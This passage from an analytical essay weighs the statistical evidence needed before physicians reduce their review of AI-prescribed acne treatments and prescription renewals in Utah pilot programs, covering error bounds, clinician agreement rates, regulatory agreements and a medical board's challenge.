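| 250 (renewals, each drug class) | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 500 (acne, second stage) | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If physicians find no errors in both acne stages, the 600 patients together give a bound of 0.5 per cent.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error would do. By the same rule as in the pharmacy, a bound of 3 per cent justifies skipping a review only if an undetected error costs less than about 33 times as much as the review. That may well be true of a cream that works poorly or irritates the skin, but not of a missed drug interaction, which costs the invented pharmacy 100 times as much as a check. Rare, serious harms are harder to exclude. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a severe reaction, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that none of the first 600 patients had one.

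The pilot reduces the possible harm by limiting the task. The system can choose only from treatments people have approved in advance, and it cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that patients have weekly check-ins, that those who do not improve go to a clinician, and that the company reports to the state every month.

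The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those could be far more informative than 100 live patients if they resembled the live cases. The company also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. Agreement is an imperfect measure, because two good doctors may choose different creams, and a doctor who sees the system's choice first may accept it. If the disagreement rate in the pilot were also close to 4 per cent, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Someone would have to decide what counts as an error, preferably before seeing the disagreements.

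State approval does not fill these gaps. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expressly does not endorse the technology, but it bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

The renewal pilot has already faced a challenge of the kind Lange describes, from an authority that disagrees. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot because it feared the system would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. This was an undercutting defeater, since it concerned the safeguards and not any particular refill. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing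 every renewal and that the system had to prove consistently safe before this changed. That answers the board's concern about the first phase, but the later phases need their own evidence.

The same condition would suit the acne pilot, because a patient count alone is a poor reason to reduce oversight. If physicians found five serious errors among the first 100 patients, the system should not be allowed to prescribe by itself just because it had reached the hundredth. The size of the weekly sample also matters. If physicians reviewed 20 random prescriptions a week, they would need about 15 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, an error that affects 1 per cent of patients, though the weekly check-ins might reveal it sooner.
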